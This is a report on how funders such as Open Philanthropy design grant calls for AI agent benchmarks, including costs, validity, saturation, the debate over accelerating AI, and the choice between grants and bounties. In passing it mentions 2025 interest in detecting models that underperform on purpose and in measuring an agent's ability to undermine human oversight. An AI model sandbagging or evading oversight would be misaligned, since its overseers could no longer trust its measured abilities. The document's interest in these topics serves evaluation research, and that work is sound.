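# Grant programmes for building AI agent benchmarks: how they are designed, what they produced, and who pays for upkeep

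## What an agent benchmark is and why outside funders pay for one

Foundations, government institutes and companies run grant programmes that pay outside researchers to build agent benchmarks, which are tests of what AI agents can do. The best-documented programme began in 2023, when Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, invited proposals for tests of agents on consequential real-world tasks. It made $25 million in grants and had closed the call by late July 2024.

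An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command or clicking a link. The program returns each result to the model, which then chooses the next action, often over dozens of steps. An agent can draft a short script, as a chatbot can, but it can also run the script, read the error message and try again. Engineers call the tools, prompts and control code around the model its scaffold, and a test score depends on both the model and the scaffold. In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's GPT-4o inside two scaffolds, and it finished 8.6% of their tasks in one and 4.0% in the other.

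### The parts of a benchmark

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, an environment in which an agent attempts them, and a rule for scoring the result. Open Philanthropy's staff described the same three parts to applicants in their 2023 slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*. The call also required results from at least one existing agent, so that later users would have something to compare with. A human baseline, the score or time of people attempting the same tasks, is another point of comparison.

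The grader is the script, model or person that decides whether the agent did the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes scripts as fast and cheap but liable to reject a correct solution that their writers did not foresee. Language models handle open-ended work better, but someone has to check their verdicts against human ones. Human experts give the most trusted judgments, but they are slow and expensive. Any grader should check what the agent did to the environment as well as what it wrote, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

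Xu and colleagues built their benchmark, with a grant from Open Philanthropy, around an imaginary software firm. The agent gets a computer and access to the firm's internal websites, which host its code, documents, project plans and chat. A language model plays the agent's colleagues. One of the 175 tasks is to manage a sprint, a short fixed period of work, for a database project. The agent must carry out a chain of steps, and the benchmark awards points at each checkpoint. In the attempt that Xu and colleagues describe, the agent earned these points:

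| Checkpoint | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next sprint | 2 | 2 |
| Message the people responsible for those issues | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the project's code and run a script that measures test coverage | 2 | 1 |
| Write a summary report and share it on the document site | 2 | 0 |
| Revise the report after feedback from the project manager | 1 | 0 |

The agent copied the code but failed to run the script, and never got as far as the report. Its score combines two halves. One is the share of points earned, and the other is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 if it missed any:

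score = 0.5 × (4/8) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25

The formula gives a large bonus for finishing the task. An agent with seven of the eight points would score about 44%, and one with all eight would score 100%.

### Why agent benchmarks cost more than question sets

A set of exam questions needs the questions, an answer key and a short program to check answers against the key. For their agent benchmark, Xu and colleagues needed working websites that they could reset to the same state before each attempt. For each task, they had to write instructions, supply files and data, program the checks, and prove with screenshots that a correct attempt earned full marks. Twenty students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours on this over two months, or roughly 17 hours per task.

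Language models have begun to reduce that cost. For *STAGE-Claw* (2026), one agent wrote the tasks and another checked them, sending each back for repair 2.67 times on average. Each accepted task cost $35 to $40 and took one to two hours to produce, and human reviewers still inspected every one. Models attempted these tasks in 3 to 15 minutes each, so the cost may not hold for tasks that would take an expert a day.

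Human baselines are harder to automate. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, timed professionals working in the same environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for success and speed. About 460 attempts yielded 286 usable successes. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the study's authors put the spending on baselines at more than $150,000, plus further sums for a bounty and infrastructure. The contributor who wrote the notes still distrusted the results. METR let people abandon tasks they were stuck on, generally stopped them at about eight hours and averaged only the successful attempts, so its times for hard tasks are probably too short. Many benchmark builders do without human baselines.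 Xu and colleagues wanted to compare their agents with professionals but lacked the resources. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 32.4% included a comparison with people.

Model usage fees are an additional cost, and they recur with every new model. A 300-task run of *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that work through a web browser, cost between $166 and about $800 in November 2026, excluding website hosting. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 for one agent on eight benchmarks. On some benchmarks, the most expensive combination of model and scaffold costs a thousand times as much as the cheapest. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs many agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine benchmarks,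 according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a reliable result requires repeated runs. Eight runs of each combination would have cost about $320,000.

For question sets, a small, well-chosen subset ranks models almost as well as the whole and cuts the computing by a factor of 100 to 200. On agent benchmarks, the same method cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because each remaining task is still long and variable.

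### Construct validity, saturation and contamination

Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. Open Philanthropy's call illustrates it with a life-satisfaction survey, in which an unhappy person may give a cheerful answer. Agent benchmark scores can be too high or too low. In the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. In its successor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the grader marked it as a failure. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

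Saturation is the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured it by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by that gap's standard error to get a ratio R, then computing exp(−R²). This index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error, and 29 of their 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more. Because the index ignores how high the scores are, it also picks up benchmarks on which the top models are bunched at a low level, which they call stagnation. Saturation can be good news if the benchmark was valid and models have mastered the task, but it can also mean only that the test has run out of hard items. METR, which keeps a running record of the length of tasks agents can complete in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns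 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Contamination means that a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers in training, so a high score may reflect memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark, a widely used test of software repair, "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a different one. Agents with web access can also find the answers during the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that only name the benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both question and answer.

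### Why outside money is needed

A published benchmark is close to a public good, because one laboratory's use of it doesn't stop others from using it, and the builder cannot easily charge for a download. Xu and colleagues put in the 3,000 hours and released their code and data openly, so developers, buyers, regulators and forecasters got the information without paying towards it. A benchmark is not a perfect public good, since wide exposure increases contamination and makes the test less useful to later users. A builder could keep the tasks secret and charge for access, but Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that private benchmarks, which guard against training on the test, raise problems of trust.

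AI developers have the money to build tests, and they do build them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and classifies 68% of them as internal. This is not evidence that developers cheat, but they have a clear incentive to, because high scores bring customers and capital. A developer that tests itself also chooses the benchmark, the scaffold and which results to publish. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, by Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), describes a loop in which investors favour high scorers, which makes training for the test more valuable. The paper uses a theoretical model and a simulation, so it supports the reasoning behind this worry but doesn't measure the size of the problem.

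An outsider still has a conflict of interest if the developer pays them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its books and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

Universities are more independent, but they reward new papers. Only 7.7% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues improved on an older version. This evidence is indirect, because the review covered conference papers and would have missed repairs that nobody wrote up. Still, conferences publish few repairs, and a researcher who spends a year on them has little to show for it. Academics also struggle to pay for running the tests. One agent's full attempt at PaperBench, which involves replicating 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500.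 *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* concludes that, without a subsidy, reliable results on the most expensive tests will come mainly from the companies that build the models.

Some people in AI safety doubt that philanthropists should pay for benchmarks. The post *&lt;standup_comedian&gt; What’s the deal with evals &lt;/standup_comedian&gt;* cites the maxim "never ask a philanthropist for something capitalism gives you for free", and warns that a donor who pays for a test that laboratories would have built anyway is doing their work for them. The post also suggests that funders may like evaluations because a finished test is something concrete to point to. The objection is strongest for benchmarks of ordinary coding, where developers want good tests for their own products, and weaker for abilities that nobody sells. Open Philanthropy wanted early warning of agents that could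 steal billions of dollars or help to develop weapons, and Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that safety-minded funding supports forward-looking tests of a kind the commercial assurance market cannot cover. Developers may test for such dangers in-house, but outsiders then have to trust the results they report. The case for a grant therefore depends on whether anyone would build the benchmark without it and whether anyone outside the company could check the results.

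### Who pays

This field has three kinds of funder. Foundations give grants from private wealth, and the main example is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Government institutes can write tests themselves, hire experts to write tests with them, or pay outside groups to write them independently. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. AI companies pay outside researchers to test systems like their own, which gives the companies useful results but doesn't remove their conflict of interest.

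*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessment of the most advanced models as the work of a few specialised private evaluators, including METR, and a few government agencies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that funding for this work is concentrated in a few recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, so a change of priorities at one of them can affect many projects at once. Open Philanthropy's call offered $0.3 million to $3 million over six months to two years. Users may need a benchmark long after that, with new models to test and faults to fix.

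## Deciding whether to fund benchmarks and writing the call

Before offering money for agent benchmarks in November 2023, Open Philanthropy had to decide whether funding them would do more good than harm. Its staff believed good benchmarks could settle a dispute about how soon AI agents would change the world. Critics worried that the benchmarks would speed up AI or take money and attention from other safety research.

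### The case for funding

In 2023 some experts expected AI agents to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few sectors. Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks could not show which side was right. Most tested chatbots on self-contained questions. A few tested agents in text adventures or video games, where it is unclear what a good score implies about performance in the real world. Others tested agents on small web tasks, such as looking up a fact, which an agent could do perfectly without being close to doing a job.

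In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in late 2022, subject experts and forecasters debated the likelihood of near-term catastrophes. Sceptical and worried experts made the same forecasts for scores on MATH and MMLU, two well-known question sets, but still disagreed about the danger. Scores that matched those forecasts therefore could not change either side's mind.

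Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a high score would make a sceptic more open to the idea that agents may soon automate large parts of important professions, and a low score would reassure a worried expert for the time being. This works only if both sides agree beforehand on what a score would mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic puts the chance that agents will soon do most of an accountant's work at 5%, and a worried expert puts it at 60%. Both agree that a high score on some test is 100 times more likely if agents are that close than if they are not. After a high score, Bayes' rule raises the sceptic's estimate to 84% and the worried expert's to 99%. If the test is a video game, the sceptic may think a high score is equally likely either way, and would then stay at 5%.

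The hope was to build a scientific consensus that policymakers could use to match safety rules to near-term risks, and to give everyone else early notice. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides for applicants, added that regulators and companies already based many decisions on tests of what models can do, so better tests would improve those decisions.

### Whether benchmarks speed up AI

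Ajeya Cotra, who led the work on the call, accepted that it might speed up AI development. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (2023), published alongside the call, describes two ways this could happen. A benchmark might attract investment by revealing commercial uses, or it might help researchers compare designs and training methods more quickly. Cotra thought faster development would be harmful, other things being equal, because the world is not ready for very powerful AI. In an email to colleagues in the field, Cotra wrote, "I expect this work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI". Cotra still favoured going ahead because benchmarks would help convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and would make it possible to tie precautions to measured abilities.

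Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who is married to Cotra, made a similar case in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He argued that publishing tasks, test results and even some details of agent design significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, although it may also raise investment.

A funder who acts on such a judgement alone risks the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people could take a risky step, the most optimistic is likely to take it, even if most of the others think it a mistake. To check for this, Cotra sent a survey to 47 senior people who had worked full-time for years on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Thirty replied. Eleven were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who did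 not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour.

The survey is limited because Cotra chose the recipients and sent them a one-page account of the risks and benefits. But the recipients included academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI, and nobody named a missing school of thought when Cotra asked. Respondents were less favourable at first than in their final views, with 16 liking the idea immediately and 11 feeling torn. The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not overriding colleagues' judgement, but it cannot show how much benchmarks speed up AI.

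Some of the comments are more useful than the totals. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but only if the grants paid for small adjustments to existing models, costing less than about $1 million, and not for something like a $5 million training run on game environments. Daniel Kokotajlo chose the most favourable answer but was not confident that the plan would do more good than harm, or at least only about as confident as usual on questions of AI strategy, and saw about an even chance that Cotra had something better to do. Nate Soares had no idea, but feared that tests would give a false sense of security and doubted that anyone had a workable plan for what to do when they revealed a dangerous ability. Better benchmarks would not remove that doubt, because it concerns what people do with the results.

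Open Philanthropy addressed part of the worry by barring projects whose main aim was to build a better agent. According to the slides, builders could also keep some benchmarks unreleased, though unreleased benchmarks are poorly suited to settling public disagreements.

Despite the rule against agent-building, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people in AI safety, complained in July 2024 that at least two grants had gone to professors who build agents. One grant, of $1,045,620, went to Princeton University for a software-engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who describes the goal of their research as building intelligent agents. The other, of $547,452, went to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of web-based office work led by Graham Neubig, a co-founder of All Hands AI, which was developing an open-source software-writing agent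 called OpenDevin. The complaint quoted Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy, who had said at the webinar for applicants that building a benchmark often takes some work on a capable agent, but that most of the effort should go into measurement.

The overlap between building benchmarks and building agents is hard to avoid. Open Philanthropy required results from at least one agent, and a badly made agent would make the models look less able than they are. The people who can build a good agent often do so for a living. One reply on the forum pointed out that a funder can easily tell whether a benchmark was delivered and whether it is any good, which is not true of most research. The same person thought that without these benchmarks developers would aim at others. A grant could still indirectly support a laboratory's other work. Nobody in the thread produced evidence that either grant had led to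 better agents, or could rule it out.

People were still raising this objection after the call closed. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, a forum debate from February 2026, commenters argued that benchmarks intensify the race between companies, help them measure their own progress and attract investment. One doubted that a test result would ever alarm people, and expected that only a visible jump in ability or a frightening incident would. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, by someone who had written a task for METR, argues that METR's graph of the length of tasks agents can complete helps to cause the trend it records, even if no developer trains on METR's tasks. It compares the graph to Moore's law, the chip industry's forecast of its own steady progress, because companies see the expected rate and invest to keep up with it.

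*Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* gives the usual reply, that the leading companies already have plenty of internal benchmarks, so public ones mainly inform everybody else. This is a good answer to the claim that benchmarks give engineers a target, but a weaker one to the claim about investment, because investors do not see internal scores. It also works best for tests that companies would have built anyway, which are poor uses of a grant. A test that no company has is more useful as a warning, but it also gives engineers a new target. This conflict is mildest for tests of dangerous abilities with little commercial value. Jonathan Uesato, another of Cotra's respondents, was more confident about tests of such abilities than about tests of general ability, partly because they do less to advance AI overall.

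### Whether evaluations crowd out other safety research

A different complaint is that the money could have gone elsewhere. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) used Open Philanthropy's public database of grants to count its spending on technical AI safety. The database held $28 million of such grants for 2024 at the time, and 68% of that, about $19 million, had gone to evaluations and benchmarks. Most of these grants came from the 2023 call. Spending on everything else had fallen steeply:

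| Year | Technical safety grants, excluding evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

The analysis separates research that directly makes systems safer, such as methods for controlling a model or reading its internal workings, from investments that help later, such as training new researchers or measuring models' abilities. Its author feared that the funder would learn a great deal about how dangerous systems emerge but do little to prevent them.

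The author made the count in a few hours, classified most grants by their names alone and expected some errors. A grant-maker at Open Philanthropy agreed with most of it but said the 2024 figure was too low, because two months of the year remained and some approved grants were not yet in the database. The grant-maker also disagreed that measurement changes nothing, arguing that clear evidence of what models can do makes people more willing to pay for safeguards.

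Delays in the database can hardly explain a fall of $51 million, and the grant-maker called the underestimate modest. Benchmarks cannot explain all of it either, because about $19 million of the fall came between 2022 and 2023, and the call opened only in November 2023. Peter Favaloro, who also made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, attributed the fall to having too few grant-makers and finding surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. If Favaloro is right, the benchmark grants did not take money from other research, but running the call took up staff time, which was scarcer. His account fits Open Philanthropy's announcement in July 2024 that it would pause the call to focus on other priorities. In 2025 it published *Request for Proposals: Technical AI Safety Research*, which invited work on how models misbehave, how to see inside them and how to defend them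 against attack.

### The November 2023 call

Open Philanthropy opened the call to academics, nonprofits and independent researchers, and was willing to fund particular projects inside companies. Applicants had to produce a suite of tasks in which an agent pursues a goal by acting on an outside environment, such as a virtual machine or the internet, along with results from at least one agent. The environment could include people. In one of the funder's examples, the agent has two hours and a fixed budget to get a good dinner made for four people, one of them vegetarian, by ordering ingredients online and hiring a human to help cook.

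Cotra noted that ARC Evals, an experienced team that later became METR, was ineligible to apply because Christiano ran its parent organisation. Open Philanthropy still recommended METR's example tasks and its standard format for sharing tasks between research groups.

The funder also ruled out several neighbouring kinds of work:

- new agent designs tested on existing benchmarks
- question sets for a model that only writes answers
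- tests of whether an agent refuses harmful requests, or resists attempts to trick it into them
- tests of a model's values, ethics or fairness
- tools for good causes, such as assistants for doctors
- wider studies of AI's effects, such as randomised trials and surveys of experts.

Open Philanthropy left out refusal tests because it wanted to know how competent agents are when they do not refuse. It acknowledged the counter-argument that resistance to trickery is part of real-world ability, since agents that are easy to trick are less useful in business. It spelled out three of the call's boundaries in April 2024, so some must have been unclear at first. A separate call covered studies of wider effects. Open Philanthropy closed it in May 2024 after granting $2 million, less than a tenth of what it spent on benchmarks.

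Among eligible proposals, the funder gave priority to what it called the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

For construct validity, Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks to measure how much agents will affect the real world in the near future, so it preferred tasks that come up in a real profession. Builders could simulate parts of the setting for safety or convenience, but were to keep it as close to the real one as possible. It set a higher bar for games, because a given level of chess skill does not correspond to any particular level of usefulness at work, and sceptics and enthusiasts would draw different conclusions from the same score.

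Consequential tasks are ones whose completion would itself be important news. One of Open Philanthropy's examples came from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, who had proposed asking an AI system to make a million dollars. The working standard was lower, in that the hardest tasks should take an expert in a common and well-paid profession a few hours or more, and the rest could be shorter and simpler. Open Philanthropy warned that it might accept proposals below this standard if it did not receive enough good ones.

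A continuous scale means that scores rise gradually as models improve. Scores on several question sets had gone quickly from below 10% to above 50%, which gives little warning. Long tasks are prone to such jumps. If a task has 50 independent steps and any mistake means failure, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. If the grader instead gives credit for every step before the first mistake, the average score goes from about 35% to 78%. The improvement is still large, but the weaker agent's score now gives more warning of it.

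Open Philanthropy said it did not know how to guarantee a continuous scale, but it suggested several methods. Experts could rate how close an attempt came to success, from 0 to 100. A person could step in when the agent got stuck, and the score could depend on how often that happened. The hardest task could be split into easier ones, so a phishing benchmark might include separate tasks for researching the target, writing the email and copying a login page. Some tasks also have a natural measure with no obvious ceiling, such as how far an agent can improve a smaller AI model. The checkpoints in TheAgentCompany, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, give similar partial credit, though the bonus for finishing a task still makes the score jump somewhat at the end.

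Open Philanthropy was ready to give up other good qualities to get the three Cs. A single task could take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run. Human judges could replace automatic grading, and the same agent could do well on one run and badly on the next. A benchmark could have only ten or twenty tasks, compared with 812 in WebArena, a well-known test of web use. The funder saw a basic tension between the three Cs and those other qualities, since realistic and difficult tasks are slow, messy and hard to write in large numbers.

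These choices are reasonable for a test that has to give a warning once, but they cause problems if people will use the test for years. If an agent has a true success rate of 50%, its score on 20 pass-or-fail tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, against less than 2 points on 812 tasks. Twenty tasks therefore cannot reliably distinguish two similar models without many repeated runs. If the answer to one of the 20 tasks leaks, 5% of the benchmark becomes unusable. Long runs and human judges also raise the cost of testing each new model.

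### What changed by February 2025

Open Philanthropy issued another call in 2025, *Request for Proposals: Improving Capability Evaluations*. By then, the British and American AI safety institutes had tested new models before release with benchmarks from the first call, including LAB-Bench, on biology research, and Cybench, on hacking. Open Philanthropy had also identified things that had gone less well.

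Existing benchmarks were becoming less useful as models improved. A version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from under 2% at its release to 25%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the best score had risen from 56% to 87.7%, compared with 69.7% for human experts. OpenAI reported the 25% and 87.7% scores for its own model, o3, and had access to FrontierMath, so these were not independent measurements, but scores were clearly rising.

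High scores were also hard to interpret. Cybench measures skills that an attacker needs first, but not whether an agent can find the rare, previously unknown software flaws that the most capable hackers exploit. Luca Righetti of Open Philanthropy had explained that if a model fails an easy test of a dangerous ability, people can be fairly sure it is safe in that respect, but if it passes, they cannot be sure it is dangerous. The 2023 call had aimed for tests that would be informative whether a model passed or failed. In 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for tests that could "rule in" a risk, but acknowledged that even much harder tasks might not be enough without other evidence.

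Scores also depended heavily on how hard the testers had tried. The funder cited, among other work, METR's early test of OpenAI's o1-preview, in which the model did significantly better after METR changed the scaffold. Another study raised GPT-4's results by 26 percentage points through extra training but found no statistically significant gain from better agent designs. A low score might therefore reflect a poor set-up.

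Meanwhile, more depended on benchmark results. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies had signed safety commitments. Governments and companies were also taking an interest in "if-then" rules, which need accurate tests because they require a developer to act, for example by pausing training, once a model reaches a stated ability.

The new call therefore required each benchmark to bear on a global catastrophic risk, one that could threaten billions of lives. Open Philanthropy listed the abilities that concerned it most: doing AI research, mastering unfamiliar and hostile environments, undermining human oversight, and attacking computer systems. Applicants could propose others if they explained how these would lead to a catastrophe. The call asked for tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. It also asked builders to keep a representative set of tasks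 private, compare scores on the private and public sets to detect contamination, and document the model, scaffold and prompts behind each result.

| | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Consequential real-world work | Abilities linked to a global catastrophe |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours for an expert | Days or more for world-class experts |
| Continuous scale | High priority | A bonus |
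| Private tasks | No requirement | Required |
| Shared software | METR's task format suggested | Inspect encouraged |
| Other eligible work | None; separate call for impact studies | Evaluation science, access and infrastructure |
| Plan for upkeep | No requirement | No requirement |

Inspect is AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. A benchmark written for it is easier for other groups to run, and Open Philanthropy counted compatibility with Inspect as a bonus. It also gave credit for human baselines, and often wanted results from both professionals and novices.

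The call also offered money for work other than building benchmarks. Under evaluation science, Open Philanthropy wanted to know how a model's abilities grow with its size and computing, whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones, and how to catch a model that underperforms on purpose. It was also interested in plans for bounties to reward outsiders who beat the scores companies report. Under infrastructure, it wanted realistic sealed environments for agents, better tools for building graders, and ways for outsiders to test a model without access to its inner workings. Many benchmark teams could use these, though a single team would have little reason to build them.

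The funder's main answer to saturation was to require difficult tasks. METR's 2025 study found that the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, moving from four-hour tasks to tasks of three working days (24 hours) would delay saturation by roughly 18 months, because a sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings. The delay would be shorter if progress sped up.

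Experience since then fits this estimate. The funder cited FrontierMath in 2025 as an example of a challenging benchmark, and scores on it had reached 94% by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In computer security, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are rapidly outpacing the public benchmarks. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it has an interest in the claim. Slater also said that the tests cover basic skills and remain far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. That problem has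 more to do with construct validity, and making the tests harder would not be enough to fix it.

### Upkeep in the two calls

Neither text requires upkeep. In 2023 Open Philanthropy required applicants to produce a suite of tasks and a set of first results. It did not ask who would correct faulty tasks, keep the environment running, test new models or decide when to retire the benchmark. The grant could pay for computing and access to models, but it lasted two years at most.

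The omission is more surprising in 2025, because by then Open Philanthropy had defined a benchmark as a standard set of tasks "intended for repeated use". Several of its requests do relate to upkeep. Builders who write tasks for Inspect do not have to maintain separate software for running them. Open Philanthropy also invited proposals to convert good existing benchmarks to Inspect and to make fresh versions of popular benchmarks that had been contaminated. Its example was GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Funders rarely ask for repairs like these, but each is a project with an end, so someone would have to notice the next fault and apply again.

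The rule about private tasks even adds to the burden. A private set is useful only if someone keeps it secret, tests new models on it and publishes the scores for as long as the benchmark lasts. Open Philanthropy may have agreed on this work with individual grantees, but the call gave applicants no reason to include it in their plans or budgets.

### One proposal under both calls

An invented proposal shows how the criteria work. A university team wants to use 24 tasks to test whether agents can break into the network of an imaginary small company. A professional security tester takes 15 minutes to do the easiest task, finding an unprotected file, and six hours to do the hardest, getting from a stolen password to the payroll database. The grader gives partial credit for each machine the agent reaches, and a security expert reviews unusual solutions. The team will run two existing agents and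 publish everything.

This proposal is a strong candidate under the 2023 call. The agent acts on virtual machines, the team will supply first results, and the grant would pay for measurement. Professionals do this kind of work, which helps construct validity, though a reviewer would ask whether the imaginary company, like a real one, has staff who might notice an intruder. Six hours is long enough for the hardest task. The range of difficulty and the partial credit provide a continuous scale. The small number of tasks and the need for a human expert do not count against the proposal.

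The benchmark would not meet the criteria of the 2025 call. It tests agents, and attacks on computer systems are on the funder's list of abilities. But six hours is well short of the days the funder wanted, and robbing a small company's payroll would not show that a model could cause a catastrophe. The tasks start with a stolen password, whereas the funder wanted the whole attack, from choosing a target to doing the damage. The team has not said which real attackers its scores correspond to, and it has no private tasks. A proposal for bookkeeping tasks would have done well in 2023 but failed the first criterion in 2025.

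The security team could revise its proposal to fit the 2025 call. It could add a few operations against a defended network that would take leading experts several days, and compare the results with what a criminal gang or a state's hackers can do. It could also withhold eight of the tasks, write everything for Inspect, and time both professionals and novices. The benchmark would then cost more to build and much more to maintain. The software on the defended network would go out of date as real companies replaced theirs. Someone would have to look after the eight private tasks, and every new model would need a run against the defended network, with an expert on hand to judge it. Under either call, the team could win a grant without saying who would do this work in the third year or how it would pay them.

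## Choosing between grants, contracts, bounties and prizes

Open Philanthropy paid for its benchmarks with project grants, which give a team money for one defined piece of work over a fixed period. Other funders have used contracts, bounties and prizes. A bounty is a set payment for each accepted piece of work, while a prize is awarded after the work is done to the best entries in a competition.

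### How the four instruments differ

The usual arrangements are as follows, though individual agreements vary:

| | Grant | Contract | Bounty | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of payment | Mostly before the work | During the work or on delivery | After the buyer accepts each piece | After judges compare the entries |
| Who loses if the work fails | Funder | Buyer or contractor, as they agree | Builder | Every entrant who does not win |
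| Owner of the result | Usually the builder | Often the buyer | Usually the buyer, or the builder under licence | Usually the entrant |
| Who checks quality | Funder checks the plan; builder checks the work | Buyer, against a specification | Buyer, piece by piece | Judges, by comparison |

Suppose a team works for six months on a benchmark and then finds that its grader cannot tell good attempts from bad ones. Under a grant, the funder would have paid the team's salaries and received little of use. Under a contract, the buyer could withhold the final payment or insist on a repair. Under a bounty or a prize, the team would not be paid for its work.

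Funders' names for their programmes do not always match these definitions. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a "Misalignment Bounty" that worked as a prize, since only the best entries received money. AISI's bounty paid some money in advance, as a grant does.

### Paying for effort and paying for results

A grant pays for effort. The team can attempt something uncertain because its income does not depend on success, but the funder cannot easily see whether the team is working well. Bounties and prizes pay for results, so the funder does not need to supervise, but the payment has to be large enough to make up for the team's risk of getting nothing.

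Suppose, with invented figures, that a task takes 40 hours to build and the builder could earn £75 an hour elsewhere, so the work costs £3,000. If the buyer accepts 16% of submissions, the payment must be at least £3,000 / 0.16 = £18,750 for the builder to break even on average. Now suppose the buyer first asks for a design, which takes four of the 40 hours, approves 20% of the designs, and accepts 80% of the tasks built from them. The chance of success is still 16%, but most builders stop after four hours, so the average cost falls to £300 + 0.2 × £2,700 = £840 and the break-even payment to £840 / 0.16 = £5,250. Builders who cannot afford to work unpaid would want more in both cases.

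Payment by results also directs effort towards whatever the buyer measures. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a job has several parts and pay depends on the ones that are easy to measure, people neglect the others. A fixed wage can then work better than pay tied to results. Building a benchmark is this kind of job. A buyer can easily count the tasks and confirm that current models fail them, but only an expert can judge whether the expected answers are right, and nobody can tell at delivery whether the benchmark will still be useful in two years.

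### Bounties for single tasks

METR, which needs a large stock of long tasks to measure AI agents, ran a bounty from late 2023 to November 2024. *Bounty*, the original announcement, offered money at three stages. An idea that METR developed into a full specification earned a one-in-ten chance of $200. A specification with the agent's instructions, the environment and the scoring rules earned $200 if METR liked it. By February 2024, a working task earned three times the estimated cost of hiring a person to complete it, plus a bonus. If an engineer on $100 an hour would need ten hours, the builder would get $3,000, or $4,500 with a 50% bonus for a task that covered an important ability and was unlikely to be in any model's training data.

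Later terms simplified this to at least $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, regardless of how long it took to build. METR reasoned that harder tasks take more effort to develop and reveal more about an agent. Because the formula gave builders a reason to pad their tasks, METR did not count time spent waiting for a computer, and it could pay less for repetitive steps or untested parts.

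METR required someone other than the author, with no inside knowledge, to work through the task and log their progress, by default every 30 minutes. The author also had to supply a walkthrough and at least five examples of finished work at different levels of quality. METR expected this to be a substantial part of the labour, and described quality assurance as the main difficulty in assessing submissions. If a scoring script rejected a correct answer because of its format, or a missing file made the task impossible, an agent's score would reflect the fault rather than its ability.

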